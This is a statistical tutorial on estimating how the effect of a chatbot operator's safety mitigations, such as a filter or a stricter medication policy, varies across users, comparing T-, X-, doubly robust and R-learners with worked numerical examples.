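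Suppose an operator switches on a filter for 100 of 2,000 users, and the filter does nothing. A fifth of the users are ill, and in both arms 20% of ill users and 5% of healthy users are harmed. The 1,900 users without the filter are enough for μ̂₀ to get both rates about right. The 100 users with the filter include only about four ill and four healthy users who are harmed, so a regularised method will pull its predictions towards that arm's average of 8%. If it pulls them halfway, μ̂₁ is 14% for the ill and 6.5% for the healthy. The T-learner then estimates an effect of −6 points for the ill and +1.5 points for the healthy.

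An operator would conclude from these estimates that the filter protects ill users but harms healthy ones. Comparing the estimates with the trial's overall result wouldn't expose the mistake, because their weighted average, 0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × 1.5 = 0, is correct. A larger trial helps, but analysts with more users tend to add more characteristics, which makes the data thin again.

Kennedy (2023), in *Towards optimal doubly robust estimation of heterogeneous causal effects*, demonstrates the problem with simulated data. Each person has one characteristic, x, spread evenly between −1 and 1. The propensity score is 0.1 when x is negative and 0.9 when it is positive. The outcome curve is the same in both arms, so the true effect is zero everywhere. The curve is jagged. It climbs from 0.5 to 1.125, drops abruptly to 0.625 at x = −0.5, and then rises, falls and rises again.

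With 1,000 people, about 50 on the left-hand side are treated and 450 are not. The treated model smooths over the detail there, while the untreated model follows it more closely. If the treated model passed through the middle of the drop, at 0.875, and the untreated model followed the drop exactly, the T-learner would estimate an effect of −0.25 just to the left of the drop and +0.25 just to the right. On the right-hand side, where untreated people are scarce, the untreated model smooths too little and follows noise. The estimated effect is therefore a wavy line, although the true effect is flat.

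Kennedy compared this with an estimator that needs no outcome model. For each person it computes

(A − π(x)) Y / (π(x)(1 − π(x))),

which is Y/π(x) for treated people and −Y/(1 − π(x)) for the rest. Among people with the same x, a share π(x) have the first value and a share 1 − π(x) the second, so the average is μ₁(x) − μ₀(x), the CATE. A number with this property is called a pseudo-outcome, and the analyst fits a single model to predict it from x. Because that model's target is the effect, it can smooth heavily when the effect is simple, however jagged the outcome curves are.

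In 500 simulations with known propensity scores, the weighted estimator had about 10 times less squared bias than the T-learner, and the doubly robust estimators, which also use outcome models, had about 100 times less. In the units of the effect, these reductions are roughly threefold and tenfold. The doubly robust estimators also had nearly 20 times less variance than the weighted estimator, which is noisy because it divides outcomes by small probabilities.

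The same thing happens with yes-or-no outcomes. *Causal machine learning for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2024) simulated such an outcome with no treatment effect and a propensity that rose steadily from about 0.08 to 0.92 along one characteristic. Even carefully tuned random forests smoothed too much wherever an arm had few observations, and the T-learner's average estimate moved away from zero there.

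Both simulations have much more uneven arms than an ordinary A/B test. In an even split, each model has about the same amount of data for every kind of user. If harm also follows a similar pattern in both arms, the models smooth in similar ways and most of the error cancels in the subtraction. The error is a bigger concern for a filter tested on 5% of users, a rollout that reached some countries first, or a mitigation that users choose for themselves. Tuning the models more carefully only partly solves the problem. An analyst can test a harm model on held-out users, but cannot test an effect estimate the same way, because nobody observes a user's true effect, as the documentation of one software package notes (CausalML's *Methodology*).

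### The X-learner

Künzel and colleagues designed the X-learner for trials whose arms differ greatly in size. It starts with the T-learner's two models, uses them to estimate an effect for each user, and then fits further models to those estimates.

1. Fit μ̂₁ on treated users and μ̂₀ on untreated users, as in the T-learner.
2. Compute an imputed effect for each user. For a treated user it is the observed outcome minus the predicted outcome without the mitigation, D¹ = Y − μ̂₀(X). For an untreated user it is the predicted outcome with the mitigation minus the observed outcome, D⁰ = μ̂₁(X) − Y.
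3. Fit a model τ̂₁(x) that predicts D¹ among treated users, and another, τ̂₀(x), that predicts D⁰ among untreated users.
4. Combine the two as τ̂(x) = g(x) τ̂₀(x) + (1 − g(x)) τ̂₁(x), where g(x) is a weight between 0 and 1, usually the estimated propensity score.

An imputed effect for a yes-or-no harm is a number between −1 and 1. Step 3 therefore needs a method that predicts numbers, even if step 1 used a classifier.

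In the filter example, the imputed effects for ill users with the filter depend on μ̂₀, which was fitted to data from 1,900 people. The imputed effect is 1 − 0.20 = +0.80 for a harmed user and 0 − 0.20 = −0.20 for an unharmed one. On average 20% of these users are harmed, so the mean is 0.2 × 0.80 − 0.8 × 0.20 = 0, the true effect. For ill users without the filter, the imputed effects depend on μ̂₁, which was fitted to data from only 100 people. They are 0.14 − 1 = −0.86 for the harmed and +0.14 for the unharmed, and their mean of −0.06 still contains the T-learner's whole error.

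| | Ill users | Healthy users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True harm rate in both arms | 20% | 5% |
| μ̂₀, fitted on 1,900 users | 20% | 5% |
| μ̂₁, fitted on 100 users | 14% | 6.5% |
| T-learner estimate, in points | −6 | +1.5 |
| Mean imputed effect, users with the filter | 0 | 0 |
| Mean imputed effect, users without it | −6 | +1.5 |
| X-learner estimate, in points | −0.3 | +0.1 |

The last row uses a propensity score of 0.05, which gives the treated users' imputed effects 95% of the weight. For the ill, the estimated effect is 0.05 × (−6) + 0.95 × 0 = −0.3. The treated users are the smaller group but get the larger weight because their imputed effects rest on μ̂₀. The fewer users have the filter, the better μ̂₀ is compared with μ̂₁, and the more weight those effects get.

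If the filter is on for almost everyone, the propensity score is close to 1 and the weights reverse. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026), which uses the X-learner as a baseline, describes this case. The untreated users' imputed effects are then the informative ones, because they are calculated with the model fitted on the large treated arm.

The figures in the table are averages over many repetitions of the trial. In a single trial, the harm rate among 20 ill users with the filter has a standard error of about 9 points. The X-learner cannot remove this noise by weighting and can reduce it only by smoothing the imputed effects in step 3, which works well if the effect varies across users in a simpler way than the harm rate does.

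Künzel and colleagues prove that the X-learner has an advantage in one such case, where the effect is a linear function of the characteristics and all the weight is on τ̂₁. Let n be the number of treated users and m the number of untreated users, and suppose the outcome curves are complicated enough that a model's squared error shrinks only as the sample size to the power −a, with a below 1. The T-learner's squared error then shrinks as m^(−a) + n^(−a), so the smaller arm limits it, while the X-learner's shrinks as m^(−a) + n^(−1). For an outcome curve in one characteristic whose only restriction is a limit on its steepness, a is 2/3. With plentiful untreated users, a tenfold increase in treated users then cuts the T-learner's squared error by a factor of about 4.6 and the X-learner's by 10. For other simple effects, the paper offers only a conjecture.

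Their simulations were consistent with this. The X-learner did much better than the T-learner when 1% of people were treated and the effect was simple. The T-learner did especially well when the two arms' outcome curves had nothing in common and the effect was as complicated as the curves. They recommend the X-learner as a rule of thumb, unless the analyst strongly believes that the effect is zero for most people.

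A mitigation's effect may not be simple. Harm can depend on age, health and circumstances, while a refusal policy mainly affects people who ask about certain things, which suggests that its effect depends on fewer characteristics. But the effect may be zero for most users and large for a few, and smoothing blurs this pattern. Suppose the stricter medication policy had a small treated arm, and step 3 pulled the effects halfway towards their average of −1.2 points. The estimates would be +2.4 for the ill and −2.1 for the healthy, instead of +6 and −3. The ill users who take a drug that is dangerous to stop, for whom the true effect is +18, might not stand out. The X-learner can therefore shrink real differences when an arm is small, whereas the T-learner can create differences that don't exist.

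### Rare harms

Estimates from a small arm are less reliable when harm is rare, because one harmed user can change the estimates for many others. Suppose the useless filter is on for 100 users, the harm rate is 1% in both arms, and one of the 100 is harmed. A model that averages over the 20 most similar treated users will predict a 5% harm rate for users similar to that person, so the T-learner estimates that the filter raises their harm rate by 4 percentage points. The X-learner gives the same estimate if step 3 also averages over the 20 most similar users. If step 3 averages over all 100, the X-learner estimates no effect, but it would also miss any real difference between groups.

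*Robust X-Learner* (Uehara, 2026) calls a version of this problem "outlier smearing". One extreme value in the small arm distorts that arm's outcome model, and step 2 then carries the distortion into the imputed effect of every similar user in the large arm. Uehara had in mind outcomes such as customer spending, where a few people spend far more than the rest, and proposes a fitting method that gives extreme values almost no weight.

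This remedy is unsuitable for a rare yes-or-no harm, because the extreme values are the harmed users. The method sets its threshold for extreme values from the median size of the errors in a preliminary fit. When 99% of users are unharmed, that median is about zero, so every harmed user counts as an outlier and the fitted model predicts no harm for anyone. Uehara's *Bayesian X-Learner* (2026) distinguishes extreme values caused by contamination, which an analyst should down-weight, from those that reflect a group with a truly different effect, which the model has to represent. It handles only continuous outcomes. An operator might use such a method for a measure like days in hospital if the extreme values were recording errors, but if they were real, the method would remove the cases a safety trial is meant to find.

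### What wrong outcome models do to each estimate

Let e₁(x) = μ̂₁(x) − μ₁(x) be the error of the treated model for users with characteristics x, and e₀(x) the error of the untreated model. The T-learner's error is

e₁(x) − e₀(x).

For the X-learner, a treated user's imputed effect averages τ(x) − e₀(x), and an untreated user's averages τ(x) + e₁(x). If the models in step 3 add no errors of their own, weighting by the propensity score gives a total error of

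π(x) e₁(x) − (1 − π(x)) e₀(x).

The X-learner's estimate includes a fraction of each outcome model's error, and the larger fraction comes from the model of the larger arm. The X-learner therefore works well with unequal arms if the larger arm's model is accurate. But a large arm reduces only the errors that come from having too little data. If μ̂₀ is a straight line and harm follows a curve, μ̂₀ will still be wrong with a million users.

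The T-learner can then be the better choice, because two models with the same flaw may make the same error. If both overestimate harm among teenagers by 4 points, the errors cancel in the T-learner. In the X-learner, with the filter on for 5% of users, the error is 0.05 × 4 − 0.95 × 4 = −3.6 points, so a filter with no effect appears to reduce harm among teenagers.

These errors also make confidence intervals misleading. *Calibrated Inference for the Conditional Average Treatment Effect in the Few-Placebo Regime* (Uehara, 2026) modelled treated users' imputed effects when only 30 people were untreated, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 88% of the time. Widening such an interval does not remove the bias, because the interval is centred on the wrong value. The test used only the imputed effects that rested on the worse model. A full X-learner would have given those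 effects about 6% of the weight, so the test shows how the problem arises more than how large it usually is.

An estimator is doubly robust if it is free of bias when either the propensity model or the outcome model is right. Kennedy points out that none of Künzel and colleagues' learners has this property, including the X-learner, even though it uses both a propensity score and outcome models. The X-learner uses the propensity score only to weight its average of two estimates. If both estimates are biased, no weights between 0 and 1 can be relied on to remove the bias, even if they come from the true propensity score. In the teenagers example, the operator knows the propensity score exactly because it chose to give the filter to 5% of users, but the estimate is still wrong by 3.6 points.

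Kennedy's weighted estimator makes better use of the known propensity score. When that score is correct, the estimator's pseudo-outcome averages to the true effect whatever the pattern of harm, but it is very noisy. The doubly robust learner keeps this property and uses the outcome models to reduce the noise.

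## Estimating the effect with the doubly robust learner

The doubly robust learner, or DR-learner, starts from the T-learner's estimate and corrects it with the outcomes of users whose data were not used to fit the models. Like Kennedy's weighted estimator, it computes a pseudo-outcome for each user, then fits one model to predict this number from the user's characteristics.

### The pseudo-outcome

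For a user with characteristics X, assignment A and outcome Y, the pseudo-outcome is

φ = μ̂₁(X) − μ̂₀(X) + [(A − π(X)) / (π(X)(1 − π(X)))] × (Y − μ̂_A(X)).

The difference μ̂₁(X) − μ̂₀(X) is the T-learner's estimate. The last factor, Y − μ̂_A(X), is the prediction error of the model for the user's own arm, which is μ̂₁ for users with the mitigation and μ̂₀ for the rest. The fraction is the weight from Kennedy's weighted estimator, 1/π(X) for treated users and −1/(1 − π(X)) for untreated ones. It is negative for untreated users because the effect subtracts μ̂₀. Its size makes up for how rare the user's arm is among similar users. If 5% of similar users get the mitigation, each of them represents 20 similar users.

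In the earlier example, a useless filter was switched on for 5% of users. μ̂₁ predicted a harm rate of 14% among the ill when the true rate was 20%, and the T-learner estimated an effect of −6 points. Among ill users outside the training data, those with the filter still come to harm 20% of the time, so their prediction errors average +6 points. They make up 5% of ill users and each has a weight of 20, so the correction adds 0.05 × 20 × 6 = 6 points, and φ averages zero, the true effect.

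The same arithmetic removes any error in the outcome models, provided π is right. If the outcome models are right and π is wrong, the prediction errors average zero in both arms, and they still average zero after being multiplied by the wrong weight. The method is therefore doubly robust. The next section covers the bias when π and the outcome models are both wrong.

Suppose four users have the same characteristics, with π = 0.5, μ̂₁ = 0.08 and μ̂₀ = 0.10. The T-learner's estimate for all four is −0.02.

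| User | Prediction error | Weight | φ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mitigation, harmed | 0.92 | +2 | 1.82 |
| Mitigation, not harmed | −0.08 | +2 | −0.18 |
| No mitigation, harmed | 0.90 | −2 | −1.82 |
| No mitigation, not harmed | −0.10 | −2 | 0.18 |

A mitigation's effect on one person can only be −1, 0 or +1, so 1.82 cannot be anybody's effect. The number is large because it also represents a similar user in the other arm, whose outcome nobody saw. If an operator sorted users by φ to find the people its mitigation had harmed, every harmed user from the mitigation arm would be at the top, including those who would have been harmed without it.

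The average does have a meaning. Among 1,000 such users, split evenly, 40 come to harm with the mitigation and 50 without it if the models are right. The average of φ is then

(40 × 1.82 − 460 × 0.18 − 50 × 1.82 + 450 × 0.18) / 1,000 = −0.02.

If μ̂₁ is wrong and 60 treated users come to harm instead of 40, the same formula still gives +0.02 with the faulty predictions in it, which is the true difference between 12% and 10%. But averages of φ are noisy because the standard deviation of φ among these users is 0.57, about 29 times the effect. The average over 1,000 of them therefore has a standard error of 1.8 points.

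Kennedy's weighted pseudo-outcome is even noisier, because its weight multiplies the whole outcome, while the weight in φ multiplies only the part that the models failed to predict. How much this reduces the variance depends on the outcome. In the example, φ has only 9% less variance, because most users have an outcome of 0 and add little noise to the weighted version. If the operator had recorded safety instead, with 1 for every unharmed user, the variance of φ would be the same, but the weighted version would have 11 times as much.

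### The algorithm

Kennedy sets out the learner as follows.

1. Divide the users at random into two parts.
2. On the first part, fit the propensity model π̂ and the outcome models μ̂₁ and μ̂₀.
3. Use these models to compute φ for each user in the second part.
4. Still on the second part, fit a model that predicts φ from the characteristics of interest.
5. Swap the two parts, repeat steps 2 to 4, and average the two models' estimates.

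Averaging φ over everyone gives the augmented inverse-probability-weighted (AIPW) estimate of the average effect, which statisticians have used since the 1990s. Kennedy credits van der Laan with first proposing, in 2005, to regress φ on characteristics instead of averaging it. Kennedy added a guarantee on the error of the resulting CATE estimate that holds for almost any method in step 2.

Step 4 needs a method that minimises squared error, because φ equals the CATE only on average. Outlier-resistant methods are unsuitable here, as they are in the X-learner when harms are rare.

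Cross-fitting means fitting the models on one part of the data, computing φ on another, and then swapping the parts. It is necessary because a flexible model partly memorises the users it was trained on. If a deep decision tree predicted each training user's outcome perfectly, the prediction errors would all be zero, and φ would reduce to the T-learner's difference without any correction. *On Weighted Orthogonal Learners for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Morzywołek, Decruyenaere and Vansteelandt, 2024) gives a more technical reason. When the models are fitted to the same users whose pseudo-outcomes they compute, those pseudo-outcomes depend on each other, but the usual guarantees for the regression in step 4 assume independent rows. For the same reason, an operator with several conversations per user should split the data by user, so that nobody appears in both parts.

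Cross-fitting requires splitting the users into at least two parts, and analysts often use five or ten. With five, each round fits the nuisance models on 80% of users and computes φ for the other 20%. The large training share helps when harm is rare, because the training data then include few harmed users. Published recipes differ in how they fit the effect model. *Using Individualized Treatment Effects to Assess Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Sechidis, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which applies the learner to drug trials, fits a separate effect model to each fifth of the users and averages the five. Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend cross-fitting only the nuisance models and fitting the effect model on all users. The second recipe seems safer for finding small groups, because if a group is 5% of users, its members in each fifth make up only 1% of the full sample. An earlier version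 of Kennedy's paper used three parts, with the propensity and outcome models fitted on separate ones, but the published algorithm dropped this three-way split.

The DR-learner's advantage over the X-learner is clearest when an effect is concentrated in a few people. Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated 500 people, 5% of whom were treated. The treatment raised the outcome by 0.5 for a fifth of people and did nothing for the rest, so it affected only about five of those treated. Learners that relied on outcome models alone, including the X-learner, failed, while those that also used the propensity score did better. When the effect was the same for everyone and the outcome curve was complicated, the DR-learner was about as accurate as the X-learner.

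The choice may matter less in a large randomised test. The same authors analysed advertising trials by the company Criteo, which recorded ten characteristics for each of about 14 million website visitors. Every learner they tried except the S-learner performed about equally well.

### Averages for named groups

An operator that only wants the effect in a few groups named before the trial does not need a second-stage model after computing φ. The average of φ within a group is the AIPW estimate of its GATE, and its standard error is the standard deviation of φ in the group divided by the square root of the number of users in the group. Regressing φ on group indicators gives the same averages, and nearly the same standard errors if they are heteroskedasticity-robust, meaning that they allow the noise to differ between groups.

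Suppose the medication trial had 10,000 users and its estimates happened to equal the true effects. All figures below are in percentage points.

| Users | Number | Average of φ | Standard deviation of φ | Standard error | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-term illness | 2,000 | +6 | 67 | 1.5 | +3.1 to +8.9 |
| No long-term illness | 8,000 | −3 | 56 | 0.6 | −4.2 to −1.8 |
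| Everyone | 10,000 | −1.2 | 58 | 0.6 | −2.3 to −0.1 |

The 9-point difference between the two groups has a standard error of √(1.5² + 0.6²) = 1.6 points, which gives an interval from about 6 to 12.

These intervals treat the outcome models as known, although the analyst estimated them. Chernozhukov and colleagues explain that this is legitimate in large samples if the nuisance models are accurate enough, because small errors in them barely change the average of φ. Their example estimates how access to a 401(k) pension plan affects American households in five income bands. They explain that an ordinary 95% interval suits an analyst who chose one band in advance, but reporting all five requires wider intervals that hold for every band at once. For five separate groups, this means multiplying the standard error by about 2.57 instead of 1.96.

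In an evenly randomised trial, an operator could instead subtract one arm's harm rate from the other's within each group. In the table above, this would give the same standard errors, because illness was the only characteristic on record. Averaging φ is more precise when the outcome models can predict who comes to harm within a group. If they explain 10% of the variance in each arm, the standard error falls by about 5%, as if the trial had 11% more users. Rare harms are hard to predict, so the gain will often be about this small. Averaging φ is much more useful in a rollout without randomisation, because the simple difference would be biased.

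### What goes into each model

In a randomised trial, the operator should use the actual assignment probability π in φ instead of estimating it. Sechidis and colleagues point out that with the true π, the AIPW average is guaranteed to approach the true effect as the sample grows, even if the outcome models are poor. Using a fitted propensity model removes this guarantee, because a flexible model may fit chance differences between the arms as if they were a real pattern of assignment. In a randomised staged rollout, π depends on the week when the user joined, and the outcome models should include that week as a characteristic.

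Knowing π also lets the operator use outcome models from any good source. Chernozhukov and colleagues note that companies often have plenty of data from before an experiment, when nobody had the treatment, and can use it to learn the baseline outcome. If harm rates have changed since then, μ̂₀ will be somewhat wrong, but with the true π this adds noise, not bias. When the mitigation arm is small, they also suggest the DRX-learner, which combines the doubly robust learner with the X-learner. The analyst fits μ̂₀ on the large arm, models the effect among treated users, and adds the two to get μ̂₁.

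The second stage can use fewer characteristics than the first. In a rollout that reached ill users sooner, the nuisance models have to include illness, or the comparison will be biased. But an operator that wants to know only how the effect varies with age can regress φ on age alone, which gives the average effect at each age across ill and healthy users. The X-learner would first have to estimate how the effect depends on every characteristic and then average over all of them except age. Morzywołek and colleagues used fewer characteristics in the second stage of a study of intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury. Their outcome and propensity models used a long medical record, while the second stage used only four measurements that doctors consult when deciding on dialysis: potassium, blood acidity, fluid intake and fluid output.

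A short list also makes the results easier to interpret and the uncertainty easier to state. If the second stage is an ordinary linear regression on a few characteristics, its usual robust standard errors apply, whereas a random forest on fifty gives a prediction for each kind of user with no ready-made confidence interval. But a linear regression can predict badly at extreme values. In the Criteo data, a few visitors had extremely low values of one characteristic, and a line or curve fitted to the bulk of visitors gave wild predictions for them. Grouping such a characteristic into bands avoids this.

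### Users who almost always or almost never get the mitigation

Dividing by π or 1 − π can make φ very large when π is close to 0 or 1. If users like the four above got the mitigation only 2% of the time, a treated user who came to harm would have φ = −0.02 + 0.92 / 0.02 = 45.98. In a group of 1,000, that one person would move the estimated effect by 4.6 percentage points. *Overlap-weighted orthogonal meta-learner for treatment effect estimation over time* (2025) proves more generally that the variance of φ grows without limit as overlap disappears.

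In *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation*, Yang, Thomas and Li (2026) measured the error in AIPW estimates of an average effect, using simulated samples of 500 people with a true effect of 1. With 40% treated and good overlap, the root mean squared error was 0.11. With 10% treated and poor overlap, it was 2.31, even though both nuisance models had the right form. Plain outcome regression had an error of 0.51. When only the propensity model was right, the AIPW error rose to 4.06, so double robustness gave very little protection in samples of this size.

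Trimming, which leaves out people with a propensity score very close to 0 or 1, largely fixed the problem. With a cut-off of 0.05, the errors of 2.31 and 4.06 fell to 0.25 and 0.26. But the simulated effect was the same for everyone, so leaving people out could not change the true average effect. In a real analysis, the effect can differ between users, and the trimmed estimate describes only those who remain. If a filter is on for nearly every teenager, trimming will remove most teenagers, and the operator has to report that it cannot estimate the effect on them.

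Clipping, a common alternative, keeps everyone and replaces extreme scores with a limit such as 0.05. This makes the estimate more stable but brings back part of the outcome models' error. If the true π is 0.01 and the analyst uses 0.05, the correction removes only a fifth of the error in μ̂₁. An analyst who clips should vary the limit and check whether the group estimates change.

None of this applies to a trial that gives a filter to a random 5% of users. No kind of user is missing from either arm, and π is 0.05 for everyone, so trimming at 0.1 would discard the entire trial. The estimates will be noisy because the filter arm is small, and only more users with the filter or better outcome models can reduce that noise.

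Poor overlap also makes results depend on the random split used for cross-fitting. In the intensive-care study, doctors started early dialysis for about 3% of the 3,728 patients, and the DR-learner's results varied a great deal between runs of the analysis. Repeating the whole procedure with several random splits is an easy way to check for this problem. If the sign of a group's estimated effect changes between splits, the data cannot support a claim about that group.

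### The R-learner and other weighted learners

The R-learner avoids dividing by the propensity score. It needs π and one outcome model, m̂(x), which predicts harm among users with characteristics x in both arms together. The analyst then looks for the function τ that minimises the sum over users of

[(Y − m̂(X)) − (A − π(X)) τ(X)]².

If the mitigation raises the rate of harm by τ, the rate should be (1 − π)τ higher than m̂ predicts among users who get the mitigation and πτ lower among those who don't. The R-learner finds the τ that best fits the observed differences from m̂'s predictions. Nie and Wager developed it from a method that Robinson published in 1988, and the "R" stands for both "Robinson" and "residual", another word for a prediction error.

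Most software carries out the minimisation as a weighted regression that predicts (Y − m̂(X)) / (A − π(X)) from the user's characteristics and weights each user by (A − π(X))². For the four users above, m̂ is 0.09, so the values to predict are 1.82, −0.18, −1.82 and 0.18. These are the same as φ, and the weights are equal. So in an evenly split trial, the DR-learner and the R-learner are the same method, provided m̂ is the average of μ̂₁ and μ̂₀.

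They differ when π is far from 0.5. At π = 0.02, a harmed user with the mitigation has a value of 0.92 and a weight of 0.96. A harmed user without it has a value of −45 but a weight of only 0.0004, so no single user can dominate the estimate.

The price is a change in what the learner estimates. Morzywołek and colleagues show that the DR-learner and the R-learner belong to one family, the weighted orthogonal learners. ("Orthogonal" means that small errors in the nuisance models have almost no influence on the result.) Each member minimises the squared error of the estimated effect, averaged over users with some weight w(X). If the second stage uses all the characteristics and is flexible enough to fit the CATE, the weight makes no difference to the target. If it leaves characteristics out, the target becomes a weighted average,

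E[w(X)(Y(1) − Y(0)) | V] / E[w(X) | V],

where V stands for the characteristics that remain. A model that is too simple, such as a straight line through a curved effect, similarly gives the best fit for the users with the most weight.

Suppose the stricter medication policy had reached 50% of healthy users and 95% of ill users, and an analyst fitted a second stage without user characteristics, which gives a single estimate for everyone.

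| Learner | Weight | Users the average describes | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DR-learner | 1 | Everyone | −1.2 points |
| R-learner | π(1 − π) | Mostly those with a real chance of either policy | −2.6 points |
| Propensity-weighted DR-learner | π | Those who got the stricter policy | −0.1 points |

All three numbers are correct averages of the same two effects, −3 for healthy users and +6 for ill users. The R-learner gives ill users a weight of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and healthy users 0.25, so its estimate reflects little of the harm the policy does to ill users. If the second stage included illness, all three learners would recover −3 and +6. The same problem can arise in a more detailed model if it omits a characteristic that affects both who gets the mitigation and how much it helps.

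Morzywołek and colleagues defend the R-learner's weighting for medicine, arguing that a study should concentrate on patients who could plausibly get either treatment, because doctors are unsure how to treat them. This argument applies less well to a safety policy that an operator plans to launch for everybody, since the launch will also reach the users who get little weight. It makes more sense if the operator will go on deciding case by case. The propensity-weighted version is suited to estimating what a policy has done to the people who already had it. It also needs no μ̂₁ and works even when some users had no chance of getting the mitigation.

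The R-learner was the most accurate in all three of the paper's simulations, which had 500 people in each part of the data, but its lead was small in the one where the propensity score was hard to estimate. In that simulation, the DR-learner did worse than the T-learner and varied widely between runs. But the R-learner depends more on the propensity model. Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that a perfect outcome model corrects for a badly wrong propensity score in the DR-learner but not in the R-learner. They suggest a compromise that keeps φ and weights the second-stage regression by the square of π(1 − π). This keeps the double robustness and stops extreme values from dominating, but like the R-learner it gives more weight to users with good overlap, so an analyst who uses it should report how much of the total weight each group received.

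## What errors in the nuisance models do to the estimate

Double robustness protects the estimate if either the propensity model or the outcome models are right. In a rollout without randomisation, an analyst usually has to assume that all of them are somewhat wrong, and so needs to know how large the resulting error can be and which groups it will affect.

### The bias of the doubly robust estimate

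Consider users who share the characteristics x, and treat the fitted models π̂, μ̂₁ and μ̂₀ as fixed. Cross-fitting allows this, because the models come from other users' data. A share π of these users get the mitigation. Their prediction errors average μ₁ − μ̂₁, and the pseudo-outcome φ gives each error a weight of 1/π̂. Among the remaining users the errors average μ₀ − μ̂₀ and the weight is −1/(1 − π̂). The average of φ is therefore

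μ̂₁ − μ̂₀ + (π/π̂)(μ₁ − μ̂₁) − ((1 − π)/(1 − π̂))(μ₀ − μ̂₀).

Subtracting the true effect, μ₁ − μ₀, and collecting terms leaves the bias at x:

(π − π̂) × [(μ₁ − μ̂₁)/π̂ + (μ₀ − μ̂₀)/(1 − π̂)].

The formula shows why the estimate is doubly robust. The term π − π̂ is zero when the operator knows π, as in a randomised trial, and the bracket is zero when both outcome models are right. When both kinds of model are wrong, the formula multiplies their errors.

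Suppose the operator of the medication chatbot rolled out its stricter policy without randomising. The policy raises harm among ill users from 10% to 16%, but the outcome models smooth so heavily that they predict 10% for ill users in both arms. The T-learner then estimates an effect of 0 instead of 6 percentage points. How much of this error the DR-learner removes depends on the propensity model.

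Suppose half of all users got the policy but only 30% of ill users did, and the propensity model gives everyone a probability of 50%. The bias is (0.3 − 0.5) × 0.06 / 0.5 = −0.024, so the doubly robust estimate is 3.6 points, which is below the true 6 but closer than the T-learner's 0. If instead only 5% of all users but 15% of ill users got the policy, and the model gives everyone 5%, the bias is (0.15 − 0.05) × 0.06 / 0.05 = 0.12. The estimate is then 18 points, and its error of 12 points is twice the T-learner's. Each treated ill user has a weight of 20 when the right weight is about 7, so the correction is three times too large.

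If μ̂₁ is the only wrong outcome model, the DR-learner applies π/π̂ times the right correction. Any multiple between 0 and 2 brings the estimate closer to the truth than no correction would. Overestimating π therefore leaves part of the T-learner's error in place, while estimating it at less than half its true value makes the error larger than the T-learner's. Clipping very low propensity scores raises π̂, so any error it introduces is in the safer direction.

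### The same errors in other learners

The same nuisance-model errors affect the X-learner and the R-learner differently. The true effect for the ill users is 6 points. The table gives each learner's estimate of it, assuming that the second-stage models add no error and that the R-learner's m̂ is the average of the two outcome predictions weighted by π̂.

| Ill users who get the policy | Predicted harm, both arms | T-learner | X-learner | DR-learner | R-learner |
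| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30%, estimated as 50% | 10% | 0 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 15%, estimated as 5% | 10% | 0 | 5.7 | 18.0 | 6.2 |
| 15%, estimated as 5% | 16% | 0 | 0.3 | 5.4 | 1.9 |

In the middle row, the X-learner is nearly right because it gives 95% of the weight to imputed effects that depend on μ̂₀, which is correct in that row. In the bottom row, μ̂₀ is wrong and the X-learner's estimate is close to zero. The DR-learner is more sensitive to errors in μ̂₁, because it divides them by 0.05 and errors in μ̂₀ by 0.95. When few users get a mitigation, the DR-learner is therefore most exposed to errors in the small arm's model, and the X-learner to errors in the large arm's model. The small arm usually has the worse model, so the middle row's situation is likely to be more common than the bottom row's.

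The R-learner does not divide by π̂, so it does not overshoot in the middle row. But even when m̂ is perfect, an error in π̂ shrinks its estimate. The true effect is multiplied by π(1 − π) / (π(1 − π) + (π − π̂)²), which is 0.93 when π is 0.15 and π̂ is 0.05, and 0.84 when π is 0.3 and π̂ is 0.5.

The direction of the errors also matters. Suppose both outcome models predict too little harm by 4 points, with π at 0.3 and π̂ at 0.5. The errors cancel in the T-learner, so its estimate is exactly right, but they add up in the DR-learner, whose estimate is 3.2 points too low. If one model is instead 4 points too low and the other 4 points too high, the T-learner is off by 8 points and the DR-learner is exactly right. A risk factor missing from both outcome models will often push their predictions the same way, so the DR-learner's correction can make the estimate worse in a fairly ordinary situation.

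### Error that shrinks as a product

No fitted model is exactly right, so what an analyst can use in practice is a limit on the error when every model is slightly wrong. Kennedy proves one as Theorem 2 in the 2020 version of the paper:

E[(τ̂(x) − τ(x))²] ≲ R*(x) + E[(π̂(x) − π(x))²] × {E[(μ̂₁(x) − μ₁(x))²] + E[(μ̂₀(x) − μ₀(x))²]}.

The left-hand side is the DR-learner's expected squared error at x. R*(x) is the squared error of an "oracle", an imaginary analyst who sees both potential outcomes of every user and fits the same second-stage method to the true differences. The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The remaining term is the propensity model's squared error times the sum of the outcome models' squared errors.

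The theorem allows any method for the nuisance models, but it has three conditions:

- The analyst fits the propensity model, the outcome models and the second stage on three independent samples.
- The true and estimated propensity scores stay between some ε and 1 − ε, with ε above zero.
- The second-stage method is stable. Adding a constant to every pseudo-outcome adds the same constant to every prediction, and two outcomes with the same average at each x lead to errors of similar size.

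The product comes from squaring the bias formula. Since (a + b)² is never more than 2a² + 2b², the squared bias is at most 2/ε² times the product of the squared errors. Because π̂ and the outcome models are fitted on independent samples, the average of the product equals the product of the averages. The factor 2/ε² is 8 if every estimated score is 0.5, but 800 if scores can be as low as 0.05. The theorem includes this factor in its unstated constant, so an operator can use it to see how the error shrinks with more data, but not how large the error is in a given rollout.

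Improvements to the two models compound in the DR-learner's estimate. In the example where the DR-learner estimated 18 points, suppose the analyst halves both errors, so that π̂ is 0.10 and μ̂₁ is 0.13. The T-learner's error falls from 6 points to 3, and the DR-learner's falls from 12 to 1.5.

How fast the models improve as the number of users, n, grows depends on how complicated the true curves are. With four characteristics and curves limited only in how steep they can be, a good nuisance model's squared error shrinks as n^(−1/3), and the product of the two models' squared errors shrinks as n^(−2/3). Ten times as many users then cut each model's squared error by a factor of 2.2 and the product by 4.6. With 20 characteristics, the factors are only 1.2 and 1.5. The errors shrink much faster if just a few characteristics matter, even when the analyst doesn't know which. Kennedy's result for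 that case implies that ten times as many users cut each model's squared error by a factor of 10 and the product by 100.

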